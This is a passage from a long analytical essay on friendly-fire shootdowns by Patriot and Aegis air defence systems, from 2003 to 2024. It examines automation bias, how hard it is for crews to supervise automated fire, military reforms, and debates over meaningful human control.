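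Some evidence supports the board. Riggs describes a display called track amplification data, which would have shown whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. About 160 km to the south, another battery, Alpha, had a similar alarm that night when the second F/A-18, previously an unknown track, suddenly appeared as a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data, and that jet survived.

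Alpha had more time because it was farther from the front. The battery that fired believed a missile was seconds from hitting it, and it launched its missiles before anyone could check the data. The director would also have had little time to abort. An interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s reaches a target 20 km away in 20 seconds, though nobody has published the actual distance. In that time he would have had to realize that his order had fired the missiles, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, find evidence against it and order the abort. Aborting wrongly could have let a real missile through, and prewar intelligence briefings had predicted attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

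The board's claim is also difficult to check. Riggs says that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. Investigators could still interview the crews and use other sources, but they would have struggled to show what the director could see at a particular second. Hawley therefore has the better argument about the decision to abort, because the director may not have had time to find and use contrary evidence even if it existed somewhere in the system.

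The order itself is easier to criticize, because the director could have asked which mode the batteries were in before he readied the launchers. The reason to ask was clear without hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command also found violations of standard launch procedures, but its summary gave no details. Still, the standby arrangement was at most ten days old, and Hawley says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley isn't neutral, since the accidents supported his 1992 warning. But the commanders who set up the workaround bear more responsibility than the director, who gave a familiar order under it.

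### Why a rare error produced so many false alarms

The two shootdowns had different technical causes, but both happened in a war with very few enemy missiles and a great many friendly flights. In those conditions, a large share of missile alarms can be false even if the software classifies aircraft correctly almost every time.

Suppose that friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights and the software misreads 1 flight in 10,000 as a missile. That gives four false alarms. Suppose also that the enemy fires ten real missiles and the software detects them all. The share of alarms that are false is

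4 / (4 + 10) ≈ 29 percent.

In this illustrative example, the software classified 39,996 of the 40,000 flights correctly, but almost a third of its alarms were false. The real numbers were similar.

| | Illustration | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| Real missiles | 10 alarms | 9 engagements |
| Friendly aircraft | 4 alarms | 2 shootdowns |
| Share that were mistakes | 29 percent | 18 percent |

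The illustration column counts alarms, while the Iraq column counts only the tracks that Patriot fired at. Riggs says there were hundreds of false missile tracks, which the Army's published account of Patriot's performance didn't acknowledge. If there were 200 of them and nine real missiles, about 96 percent of the alarms were false. Crews must have dismissed nearly all of these, so they were catching most of the software's errors. The F/A-18 track was harder to dismiss because, according to Riggs's sources, it didn't look like any false track the crews had seen before.

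An error rate per flight also does not show how many chances there were for a mistake, because several batteries might track the same aircraft. If each of 60 fire units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. No unit saw every flight, but some would have seen the same aircraft repeatedly, and the Defense Science Board also put the possible number in the millions. An error as rare as one in a million could then produce two or three false alarms from misread aircraft. False tracks caused by interference would add to that number.

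The same error rate would matter much less in a large missile attack. If the enemy fired 1,000 missiles instead of ten, the four false alarms would make up only 0.4 percent of the total, and an operator who stopped to question each alarm would probably do more harm than good. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq, where it calculated that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

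A crew may still be right to fire even when a high share of alarms are false. Bertuccelli argues that a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten. In the illustration, firing at every alarm would kill an average of 0.6 airmen per alarm if every misread jet carried two people. Never firing would lead to more deaths than that if each real missile killed even one person. By these figures, firing is the better choice for a crew that has no time to check.

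But the lieutenant had about a minute, and Alpha's officers had time to look at the data, so they could choose between firing at once and checking first. A few seconds of checking could save a friendly jet and still leave time to stop a real missile. The false-alarm rate is a strong argument for checking whenever there is time, and for training crews to know what to look for.

Riggs reports that crews had changed their behavior by the next day. After losing contact with the battalion, the battery that had fired at White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

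After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to engage, even in self-defense, and required specific permission for each shot. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Patriot crews faced no more ballistic missiles during the rest of the campaign and did not fire again.

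## What the Army learned about supervising Patriot after 2003

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how a Patriot crew could be alert at the right moment. In an email, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, who told his director that the 2003 shootdowns hadn't surprised him. Vane then asked the laboratory to find out what had gone wrong with the people running Patriot. Much of the public evidence about how the Army supervised the system afterward comes from Hawley's team, so outside checks on the team's findings are especially valuable.

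### The inquiry

In the summer and fall of 2004, the team read documents from the official boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached the point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to have them reconstructed again. The team answered with a chain of causes. A case study like this can show how causes fit together, but it can't measure how much each one contributed.

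The chain began when designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, an approach the team called "undisciplined automation". Nobody had worked out exactly what the leftover tasks were or whether a person could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers didn't fully fix the problem, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors and never tested that assumption.

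The team also found too much trust in the software, which researchers call automation bias. Vane had complained of an "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley traced this trust partly to Patriot's apparent success in 1991. Units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, by practicing a fixed routine. The Army's board of inquiry criticized these "rote drills" for leaving out judgment. Crews that performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat.

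*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that interviewees often called a crew's entry-level certificate a "learners permit". In one battalion's program, a crew earned it at the eighth of twelve levels, before any advanced training. A certified crew could handle situations in which everything was what it appeared to be. The board of inquiry thought Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained only to that standard.

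The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion cabins. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley described Patriot units as "very turbulent places", where people didn't stay in one job long enough to become good at it. He blamed some of the turnover on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but he blamed a considerable part of it on the Army's normal way of assigning soldiers.

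In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended that the Army reconsider what it had automated, so that operators had effective control, and develop more expert crews. By effective control, the team meant that soldiers, rather than the software, made the final decision to fire and didn't accept the software's recommendation without questioning it. The Defense Science Board conducted its own review and recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews with unannounced surprises. The Board's agreement makes the team's findings more credible because it had no stake in Hawley's earlier warnings.

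### Why monitoring is hard

The best-known problem is that attention fades. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), an Army-sponsored study, reports that Patriot operators in a war zone typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Vane's minute of panic could come at any point in a shift. The half-hour figure doesn't come from Patriot crews, who also have other work to do during a shift, so it's only a rough guide to how fast their attention falls.

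Giving operators more to do doesn't always keep them alert. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log, but people can write entries without thinking about what they mean. Training is also difficult, because soldiers rarely watch a screen for many hours until they deploy, and in an exercise they know that an attack is likely.

An operator can be alert and still not understand the situation. Researchers divide awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Suppose a track marked as a missile appears near an air base. The operator may notice the symbol at once, but to doubt it he needs to know that jets are returning to the base and to predict that a jet will soon slow down and turn. If he has left identification to the software, he may have to work this out from scratch, whereas an operator who has been identifying aircraft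 all day has probably kept up with the traffic.

This makes it slow to take back control, as Hawley had warned in 1994. As evidence, Hawley and colleagues cite a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, but they don't give the delay in seconds. As an invented example, a crew that took 10 seconds to notice a problem, 15 to understand it and 15 to check the flight data would need 40 seconds. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew would have had enough time if the British board was right that they had about a minute, but not if they had less than ten seconds, as Hawley said. The British figure is probably better, since the board had witness statements, but the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement.

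Better software doesn't necessarily make the operator's job easier. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed, probably because people check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Operators can also trust a machine too little. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that trust recovers slowly after a failure, which fits the Patriot officers' refusal to fire at 15 apparent missiles the day after the F/A-18 shootdown.

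Hawley and Mares call it a "Catch-22" that the Army automates a task because the computer does it better than a person, then relies on a person to notice when the computer is wrong. They think good design and expert crews can reduce the risk that the person will miss a mistake, but never eliminate it.

Expertise matters so much because it lets people decide quickly under pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein argues that experts recognize a pattern, recall what worked before, and briefly imagine how it would turn out this time, rather than listing and comparing options. That can take seconds, but only if they have seen something similar. A crew that had practiced only on real missile tracks would have had no pattern for a false one, and would probably have taken it for a real missile.

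Building up those patterns takes a long time. Hawley and Mares cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. A soldier who got ten hours of relevant practice a week for 50 weeks a year would need ten years. Norman's figure is a general rule, and the right number for Patriot could be quite different. Repeating the same exercise doesn't shorten the process, because after about three uses trainees recognize it and start playing to win the exercise.

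### What the Army changed

The most immediate change was that the Air Force took over engagement authority, the power to permit a shot, after the second shootdown. Hawley wrote in 2017 that it still held this authority for every Patriot shot. Requiring Air Force approval lets someone with a wider view of the air traffic refuse a shot, but it also takes time. The restriction may not have applied everywhere or lasted, since the Army's 2020 manual lets commanders delegate engagement authority.

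The Army also added a software feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. It serves the same purpose as the 2003 workaround of keeping launchers on standby, but it lets a crew ready its launchers without consenting to an engagement.

A larger change was the Fire Coordination Center, which the Army tried out in 2006 at a battalion's command post. The air defense branch had concluded that leaving engagements to two people in a van was "no longer viable". The new center's designers envisioned something like the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over the firing decision. It had to give the crew a better picture of the battle and still let them act in time. The smaller crew still had a role in 2019, when Drzymala and colleagues described two soldiers in the battery's cabin supervising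 the system directly.

Instructors also added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught soldiers to question why Patriot had classified a track as it had. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. His team also worked with the air defense school to demonstrate a course with expert instructors, repeated practice and immediate feedback. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment.

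However, the Army largely ignored the new teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still left air battle jobs before they became fully proficient. He described most of the training changes as additions to old courses.

### Errors that came back in testing

In 2006 the Army tested PDB-6, a major software upgrade meant to fix many of the problems that had contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley's team helped evaluate it. According to Hawley, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that led to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

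The test doesn't show how much of this the software caused. The soldiers had completed their scheduled training without reaching the expected level of performance, and Hawley warned that poorly prepared crews would make the results hard to interpret. A well-trained crew might have caught more of the errors. But if ordinary units were going to receive similar training, the test was a realistic warning of how they might perform.

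Army evaluators concluded that the PDB-6 software demanded more from operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley says the Army's request for approval to release the software mostly ignored the human problems. He had found the same pattern in earlier records, where evaluators dismissed operator errors as isolated training problems and nobody then fixed the training. He also criticized his own profession, whose specialists had studied controls and displays for years without warning about supervision.

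Later assessments came from outside his team. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said of a Patriot test around 2010 that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for. In fiscal year 2018, his office, DOT&E, reviewed another upgrade, PDB-8, which included changes to reduce false tracks and improve identification of friendly aircraft. DOT&E judged PDB-8's effectiveness comparable to or better than the previous version's. But it also found that "long-standing shortfalls" in training had continued, and it found new problems in how people and the system worked together. The details are classified, so the public can't tell whether the new problems made a mistaken shot more likely.

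Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 soldiers (operators, trainers and evaluators) and had each rank eight problems by how much the problems could harm a mission. The scores below run from 1 for least harmful to 8 for most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine important information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
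| Concentrating on one thing and missing others | 4.8 |
| Not knowing which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendation without thinking | 3.0 |
| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

Most soldiers ranked automation bias low, saying that their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they wouldn't simply go along with the system. This suggests that crews had been taught the lesson of 2003. It's weaker evidence that they had stopped over-trusting Patriot, since people who trust a machine too much usually don't realize it. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than others. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, but the researchers suspected that people who knew the system better were more aware of how it could mislead them.

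The score for mode awareness is also worrying. Some soldiers dismissed the problem because their training covered it, although mode confusion was central to Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Others ranked it high and said it could lead to friendly fire.

These findings are several years old, so they can't establish how well the Army was training its crews in 2025 or 2026. Some of the causes, such as long quiet shifts and frequent job changes, would probably persist under any software version. But the Army could have changed its courses or assignment rules since then, and crews with recent combat experience may have learned things that no course taught in 2019.

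### Positive human control and the untrained crew

Throughout these years, Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley said nobody had ever clearly defined it, and that in his experience it had little effect on how the Army developed or used air defense systems. Officials could say they had met it if there was "a warm body" at the console. For control to be effective, his team also required that person to understand the situation well enough to disagree with the software.

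He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A simple formula shows why:

mistaken shots = false alarms × (1 − share of false alarms the crew catches in time).

If the crew never catches any of the software's mistakes, the second factor is 1, and the number of mistaken shots is the same as it would be with no crew. A crew in automatic mode that never stops a shot and a crew in semi-automatic mode that always presses the button both let every mistake through, though the semi-automatic crew takes longer.

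Hawley's statement is too strong as a description of every crew in 2003, since crews seem to have rejected most of the false missile tracks they saw. His argument is more convincing for situations that crews hadn't seen before, because a crew that is good at rejecting familiar errors can still have almost no effect on an unfamiliar one.

### When supervision costs more than it saves

Hawley thought a high level of automation was clearly necessary against a saturation attack with ballistic missiles, because people approving or checking each shot could be overwhelmed. He also warned that operators who distrust the software may supervise it "too closely" and not give it the freedom the situation requires.

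Crews can fail to stop a shot at a false alarm or wrongly block a shot at a real missile, and the size of the attack changes the balance between these mistakes. In an invented example, again with four false alarms, a skilled crew catches three quarters of the false alarms and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the necessary shots. A nervous crew catches just as many false alarms but blocks 20 percent of the necessary shots.

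| | Mistaken shots | Real missiles left alone, out of 10 | Real missiles left alone, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire with no crew | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Crew that never intervenes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled crew | 1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Nervous crew | 1 | 2 | 200 |

The skilled crew prevents three mistaken shots in both attacks. In the small attack, relying on the crew adds very little risk, but in the large one the crew fails to fire at 20 missiles, any of which could kill many people. The crew would probably also perform worse against 1,000 missiles than against ten, since it would have less time for each. Automatic fire is therefore the better choice in the large attack, unless far more friendly aircraft are in the area than the example assumes.

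This seems to conflict with the team's own definition of effective control, in which soldiers make the final decision to fire, because in a saturation attack the software makes that decision for each missile. The two positions are consistent only if a commander's decision to switch to automatic mode for a particular attack counts as the human decision. Hawley's conditions for prudent use suggest this reading. Users have to accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and have enough expertise to judge. Developers also have to test how people and the software work together early enough to change the design.

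By these conditions, it matters what a commander knows when he turns on automatic mode. If he has checked for friendly aircraft and expects a large attack, he has judged the risk, even though he won't see the individual tracks. Nobody has judged the risk if the battery is in automatic mode just because it was the day before.

### Whether air defense has lowered the standard

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts, then at the University of Hertfordshire, cataloged 28 air defense systems with automated features. Bode and Watts, who study how states use force, also examined well-known failures, including the shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in January 2020. In Bode's summary, they argue that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations where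 crews use force. States then come to accept humans' reduced role as normal, which sets a poor precedent for future autonomous weapons.

Many states could be affected. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a summary by the group that helped publish the study, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defense systems, though not all of them can fire automatically. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the UK Parliament to recognize that weapons with automated functions are already widely used and to learn from how states operate them.

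Patriot's history until 2003 supports the argument fairly well. In Hawley's account, the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but by 2003 the operating procedure was largely automatic. The Army came to accept less human control through a series of upgrades and one apparently successful war, rather than through a single decision. The vague requirement for positive human control didn't prevent this.

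The Army's reforms after 2003 and the caution of Aegis captains after 1988 do not fit easily with Bode and Watts's argument that the accepted standard of human control has fallen. The standard can rise again, at least for a while, if an accident is serious enough. A supporter of Bode and Watts could answer that the Army's reforms added human approvals without giving people much more ability to judge. The poor results in later Patriot tests support that reply, but the new training in how to question the system counts against it.

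Another objection is that control over each shot is the wrong measure. Suppose an Aegis captain has helped to write a narrow doctrine statement, tested it against local traffic and switched it on for a particular attack. That captain may have more control over who dies than a lieutenant who approves a shot because the screen shows a missile. Bode and Watts's concern would still apply when nobody has done that preparation, or when conditions have changed since.

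The evidence, drawn from well-known failures, also has limits. It shows how human control can break down but not how often, because engagements in which the operator stopped a mistaken shot seldom make the news. Even if human control has declined, that doesn't mean crews should have to approve every shot. During a mass missile attack, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The argument is strongest as a warning that a mode people accept for emergencies can become the normal way to operate.

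### How Patriot and Aegis differ

The US Navy faced many of the same problems 15 years before the Army. Hawley and Mares say that the Navy spent more than ten years after the Vincennes shootdown studying how crews make decisions. It concluded that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, which depends on expertise, and that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting to the unexpected. It also decided to train crews as teams on their ships. The Army's inquiry reached much the same conclusions in 2004.

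*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares the two services and concludes that organizations can use the same tools and technologies very differently. That is a reasonable starting point, but Patriot and Aegis aren't quite the same tool. The table lists the differences that might explain their records, based on the practices of the Patriot crews of 2003 and the Aegis officers Scharre interviewed.

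| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The manufacturer wrote much of the logic, and crews enter settings | The ship's crew writes doctrine statements, and the captain approves them |
| Who turns on automatic fire | Operators, following orders and unit procedures | The captain, or an officer with his written permission |
| Who decides in a fight | Often a junior officer | The captain or the tactical action officer |
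| Daily practice | Long watches and drills | Regular work with real air and sea traffic |
| Usual setting | Automatic for ballistic missiles | No weapons statement active |

Writing rules locally would probably have helped most in the Tornado case, where the software's criteria were too broad. An Aegis crew could have found this problem by testing its doctrine statements on local air traffic, and then narrowed any that matched a returning jet. A better rule wouldn't have helped much in the F/A-18 case, because the radar showed a missile that didn't exist.

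The rule about who may activate automatic fire is more relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown. A captain who personally ordered a statement activated is less likely to forget that it is on than a director supervising several batteries whose settings he didn't choose. The captain can still forget, and a crew taking over may not know which settings the previous crew left on.

Seniority explains less about these shootdowns than it seems to. The lieutenant who fired at the Tornado was newly trained, but Rogers, who fired at the airliner, was an experienced captain. Both had wrong information and little time. A senior officer may be more willing to doubt what he hears or to risk waiting, but he needs some contrary evidence to act on.

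Practice is a better explanation, though it is hard to separate from the others. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with what researchers call high-reliability organizations, which stay wary and catch small errors before they grow. His examples of these organizations include aircraft carrier flight decks and nuclear submarines, but not Aegis crews. The Vincennes crew also worked with real traffic every day, so practice alone didn't prevent that disaster. Practice may have become more useful after the Navy changed what crews rehearsed.

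The missions also differed. Patriot crews in 2003 had to be ready for ballistic missiles at any moment, so they could hardly have kept automatic fire off for months, as Galluch was comfortable doing at sea. The Aegis ships' good record may partly reflect how seldom their captains used automatic fire.

There are also too few cases to be confident. In 2003, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were mistakes. Suppose Aegis crews had exactly the same chance of a mistake each time they fired, and that they fired at five air targets over some period. (The number is invented.) The chance that they would make no mistakes is

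(9/11)⁵ ≈ 37 percent.

A clean record over five engagements would therefore prove very little. The chance of a clean record at the same error rate would still be 13 percent after ten engagements and would fall to 5 percent only after about 15. The calculation assumes the engagements are independent, but the two Patriot shootdowns happened within 11 days in the same war, so they are weaker evidence of a steady error rate than two separate accidents would be.

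Which system has the better record also depends on whether one counts mistakes or deaths. Two mistaken Patriot engagements in 2003 killed three people, while the Vincennes crew's one mistake killed 290. The available cases make it plausible that local rules, clear authority and better practice reduce accidents, but don't establish by how much. A fairer comparison would require data on Aegis crews who had to fire repeatedly at incoming missiles with friendly aircraft nearby.

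## Aegis crews under repeated attack, 2016 to 2026

Aegis crews rarely fired at real missiles before October 2023, so their long record without another mistaken shootdown like the Vincennes's was based on very few shots. Since then they have fought off repeated attacks by Iran and the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel group in Yemen, often with friendly aircraft nearby. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for missiles and shot one down.

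### USS Mason off Yemen in 2016

On 9 October 2016 the destroyer USS Mason came under fire from Houthi territory. According to The National Interest's *How the U.S. Navy Is Learning to Beat Anti-Ship Missiles*, the ship's Aegis system detected two cruise missiles launching about 50 km away. The crew launched two SM-2 interceptors, a shorter-range Evolved Sea Sparrow and a radar decoy. The cruise missiles went down about 20 km and 15 km from the ship.

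The crew may not have shot down either missile. CSIS's *USS Mason Launches Three Interceptors to Defend Against Yemen Cruise Missile Attack* reports that one hit the water without being intercepted and that an SM-2 may have stopped the other. Aegis had been at sea for 33 years, but Bryan Clark, a naval analyst quoted in CSBA's *USS Mason Fired 3 Missiles to Defend From Yemen Cruise Missiles Attack*, thought this might be the first time a crew had used the SM-2 against the kind of threat it was built for. Attackers fired at Mason again on 12 October and a few days later.

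A missile flying at 300 m/s needs almost three minutes to cover 50 km. If Mason's radar did detect the launch, the crew had time to fire using any of Scharre's four levels, including Manual. The published accounts don't include the level they used.

The Navy was more concerned about how its radar had behaved. Dmitry Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* quotes the lessons drawn by SMWDC, the Navy's surface warfare tactics center. Until 2016 the Navy had learned how weather affects Aegis mainly from computer simulations and exercises off Virginia and southern California, where conditions are easier than in the Red Sea. Temperature, humidity and wind bend and absorb radar waves. Across 20 live-fire exercises, the range at which the SPY-1 radar formed a firm track varied by a factor of three to four.

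Such a difference can use up nearly all of a crew's decision time. For the 300 m/s missile in the earlier timing example, the interceptor's flight and the missile's last 5 km together took about 22 seconds. If the radar forms a firm track at 24 km, the missile is 80 seconds away and the crew has 58 seconds to decide. If the track forms at 8 km, the missile is 27 seconds away and the crew has 5 seconds.

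Only Auto-Special would be quick enough to respond within five seconds. But automatic fire can also be most dangerous in the weather where it is most needed because, according to Filipoff, the conditions that shorten radar range can also produce false contacts or make a target seem to change direction.

After the attacks, the tactics center updated what it called the "doctrines" for Aegis and the SPY radar, probably meaning the doctrine statements and radar settings that ships load. Its staff visited every ship that was deployed or about to deploy and recommended configurations. Captains still approved the statements on board, but specialists ashore gained a larger part in deciding what they should contain. Two years after the attacks, Filipoff asked whether the Navy had statements suited to the Baltic or the South China Sea, where it had less experience of local conditions.

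### Nine to 20 seconds

Sustained combat began on 19 October 2023, when the destroyer USS Carney shot down Houthi missiles and drones for several hours. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, counted 19 threats that day. Stancy reports 51 engagements in six months in *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. Nieberg (2024) reports in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* that on 26 December the destroyer USS Laboon, with help from carrier fighters, shot down 12 drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles in ten hours.

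The ballistic missiles left the least time. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," Robertson said. In that time his crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could reach it, and then make sure nobody was on the open deck near the launchers.

Published accounts of the Red Sea campaign don't specify which level of automation any Aegis crew used, or whether anyone activated an Auto-Special statement. Robertson declined to discuss specifics of the weapon systems, but his other remarks allow a few tentative inferences.

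Robertson's figure seems to rule out a manual shot like the one Galluch's team demonstrated at Dahlgren, which took most of a minute. It would fit Auto-Special, or a practiced crew in Semi-Auto or Auto SM. The comparison is rough because Robertson didn't explain when he started counting. The check for people on deck suggests that someone could hold back the launch, either by withholding an order or by leaving the fire inhibit switch at red. Robertson also said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, which suggests that they could act without waiting for him.

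Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Navy Times that Aegis in effect identifies for a crew which object is a problem and needs shooting. He was describing a system that recommends a shot to a person, but he was simplifying for a general audience, and his description isn't evidence about a particular ship.

Captains had less reason to use Auto-Special than the total number of targets suggests. Laboon's 17 targets in ten hours averaged one every 35 minutes, although some surely came closer together. Against slower targets, Carney's crew had time to consider cost as well as safety, and sometimes used the ship's five-inch gun to save missiles. A captain could have handled most such attacks with a person approving each shot, and kept automatic fire in reserve for a larger attack.

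### The missile that got close to USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the destroyer USS Gravely. The crew stopped it with the Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that is the ship's last line of defense. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024), a senior defense official confirmed this but would not say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier.

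At 300 m/s, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. The Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or up to 225 in a three-second burst, and there is hardly time for a second burst if the first one misses. Nobody can usefully review a target at that distance, so any human judgment has to come earlier, when the crew decides whether to let the gun fire by itself. The Vincennes crew had selected the Phalanx's automatic mode on one of their guns in 1988, but the public account doesn't include the setting Gravely's crew used.

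Whether automatic fire would have helped depends on why the outer defenses failed. If the crew saw the missile in time but took too long to decide, an active Auto-Special statement could have launched an interceptor sooner. If the radar found the missile late, the statement would have saved little time. If the crew fired an interceptor and it missed, more automation might have allowed a second shot but would not have made the first one hit. The Navy hasn't published enough to choose between these explanations, so the incident shows how small the final margin can be, but not that having a person in the loop made it small.

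Gravely also faced a fairly simple attack. Most intercepts until then had involved one or two targets at a time, and Ziezulewicz quotes a warning that nobody yet knew how crews and systems would perform against coordinated salvos.

### How quickly the Navy changed Aegis

Eckstein (2024) reports in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy's tactics center set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships soon after Carney's first fight. Crews sent in an account of each engagement and data from their radars and combat systems. Specialists from the Navy, Lockheed Martin and Johns Hopkins University reviewed the data and sent back advice on tactics, Houthi behavior and how to configure the ship's systems.

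By March 2024, five months after the first engagement, some ships in the region had new Aegis software for dealing with drones. The Navy and Lockheed Martin had set up a process to send out small changes without waiting for the next major version. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tested some of these changes before ships in the Middle East received them. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the tactics center, said the software changes brought "a significant increase in capability" but kept the details secret, so it is unclear whether any of the changes altered automatic fire. He described the changes to tactics as marginal. The center also added scenarios from the Red Sea to the advanced training that crews complete before deploying.

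Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that retrieving and analyzing a ship's data had taken about 40 days for the first Red Sea engagement but now took about 48 hours, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. At Carney's pace of 51 engagements in six months, a crew waiting 40 days for results would have fought about 11 more engagements before getting them. With a two-day wait, it could usually learn from one engagement before the next.

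Independent testing moved more slowly. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Pentagon testing office's review for fiscal year 2024, found too little data to judge how effective the current Aegis versions were in operation. Tests also kept showing unstable software and unreliable hardware in the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis display system. Those problems matter even when a person orders every shot, because the captain relies largely on the radar and displays to judge a track.

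Studying successful engagements can show how to find and hit a drone, but a ship's failure to recognize a friendly jet produces no engagement to study until someone fires at the jet.

### How Gettysburg's crew lost track of friendly jets

Gettysburg was the air defense command ship for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group, but its crew had little recent practice with the group. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship joined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, three days before the group's first strikes on Yemen.

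The officers of the cruiser Gettysburg did not help plan those strikes, and the sailors in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to help defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object, according to Seck (2025) in *Five minutes of chaos*.

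A new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information center late that night, as the jets were returning to the carrier. The crew had several ways to recognize a friendly aircraft, but nearly all of them had problems.

| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | The ship's equipment was faulty, and the new watch didn't know |
| Link 16, a data link on which aircraft report their own positions | It had worked poorly for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening |
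| The ship's SPY-1 radar | The crew had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Its radar was malfunctioning |
| The flight plan | The crew didn't understand it and believed all the jets had landed |
| Radio | Some messages about the returning jets went unacknowledged |

The software showed the jets as unknown, and the sailors mistook them for cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the IFF faults. The display could show old replies, omit replies in the newest secure mode, or fail to connect a reply with the right track. Sailors had noticed such faults before but had not properly reported them up the chain of command.

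The new watch's ignorance of the fault was as damaging as the fault itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 11 tracks approach the ship, of which ten are returning jets and one is a missile. Working IFF equipment gets no valid reply from the missile or from 2 percent of jets. A silent track is then a missile with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10 × 0.02) ≈ 83 percent.

If the ship's own equipment is broken, all 11 tracks are silent, and the probability that any given one is an enemy is 1 in 11, or 9 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy when it is no evidence. The crew would be even more likely to suspect an enemy if it believed that every jet had already landed.

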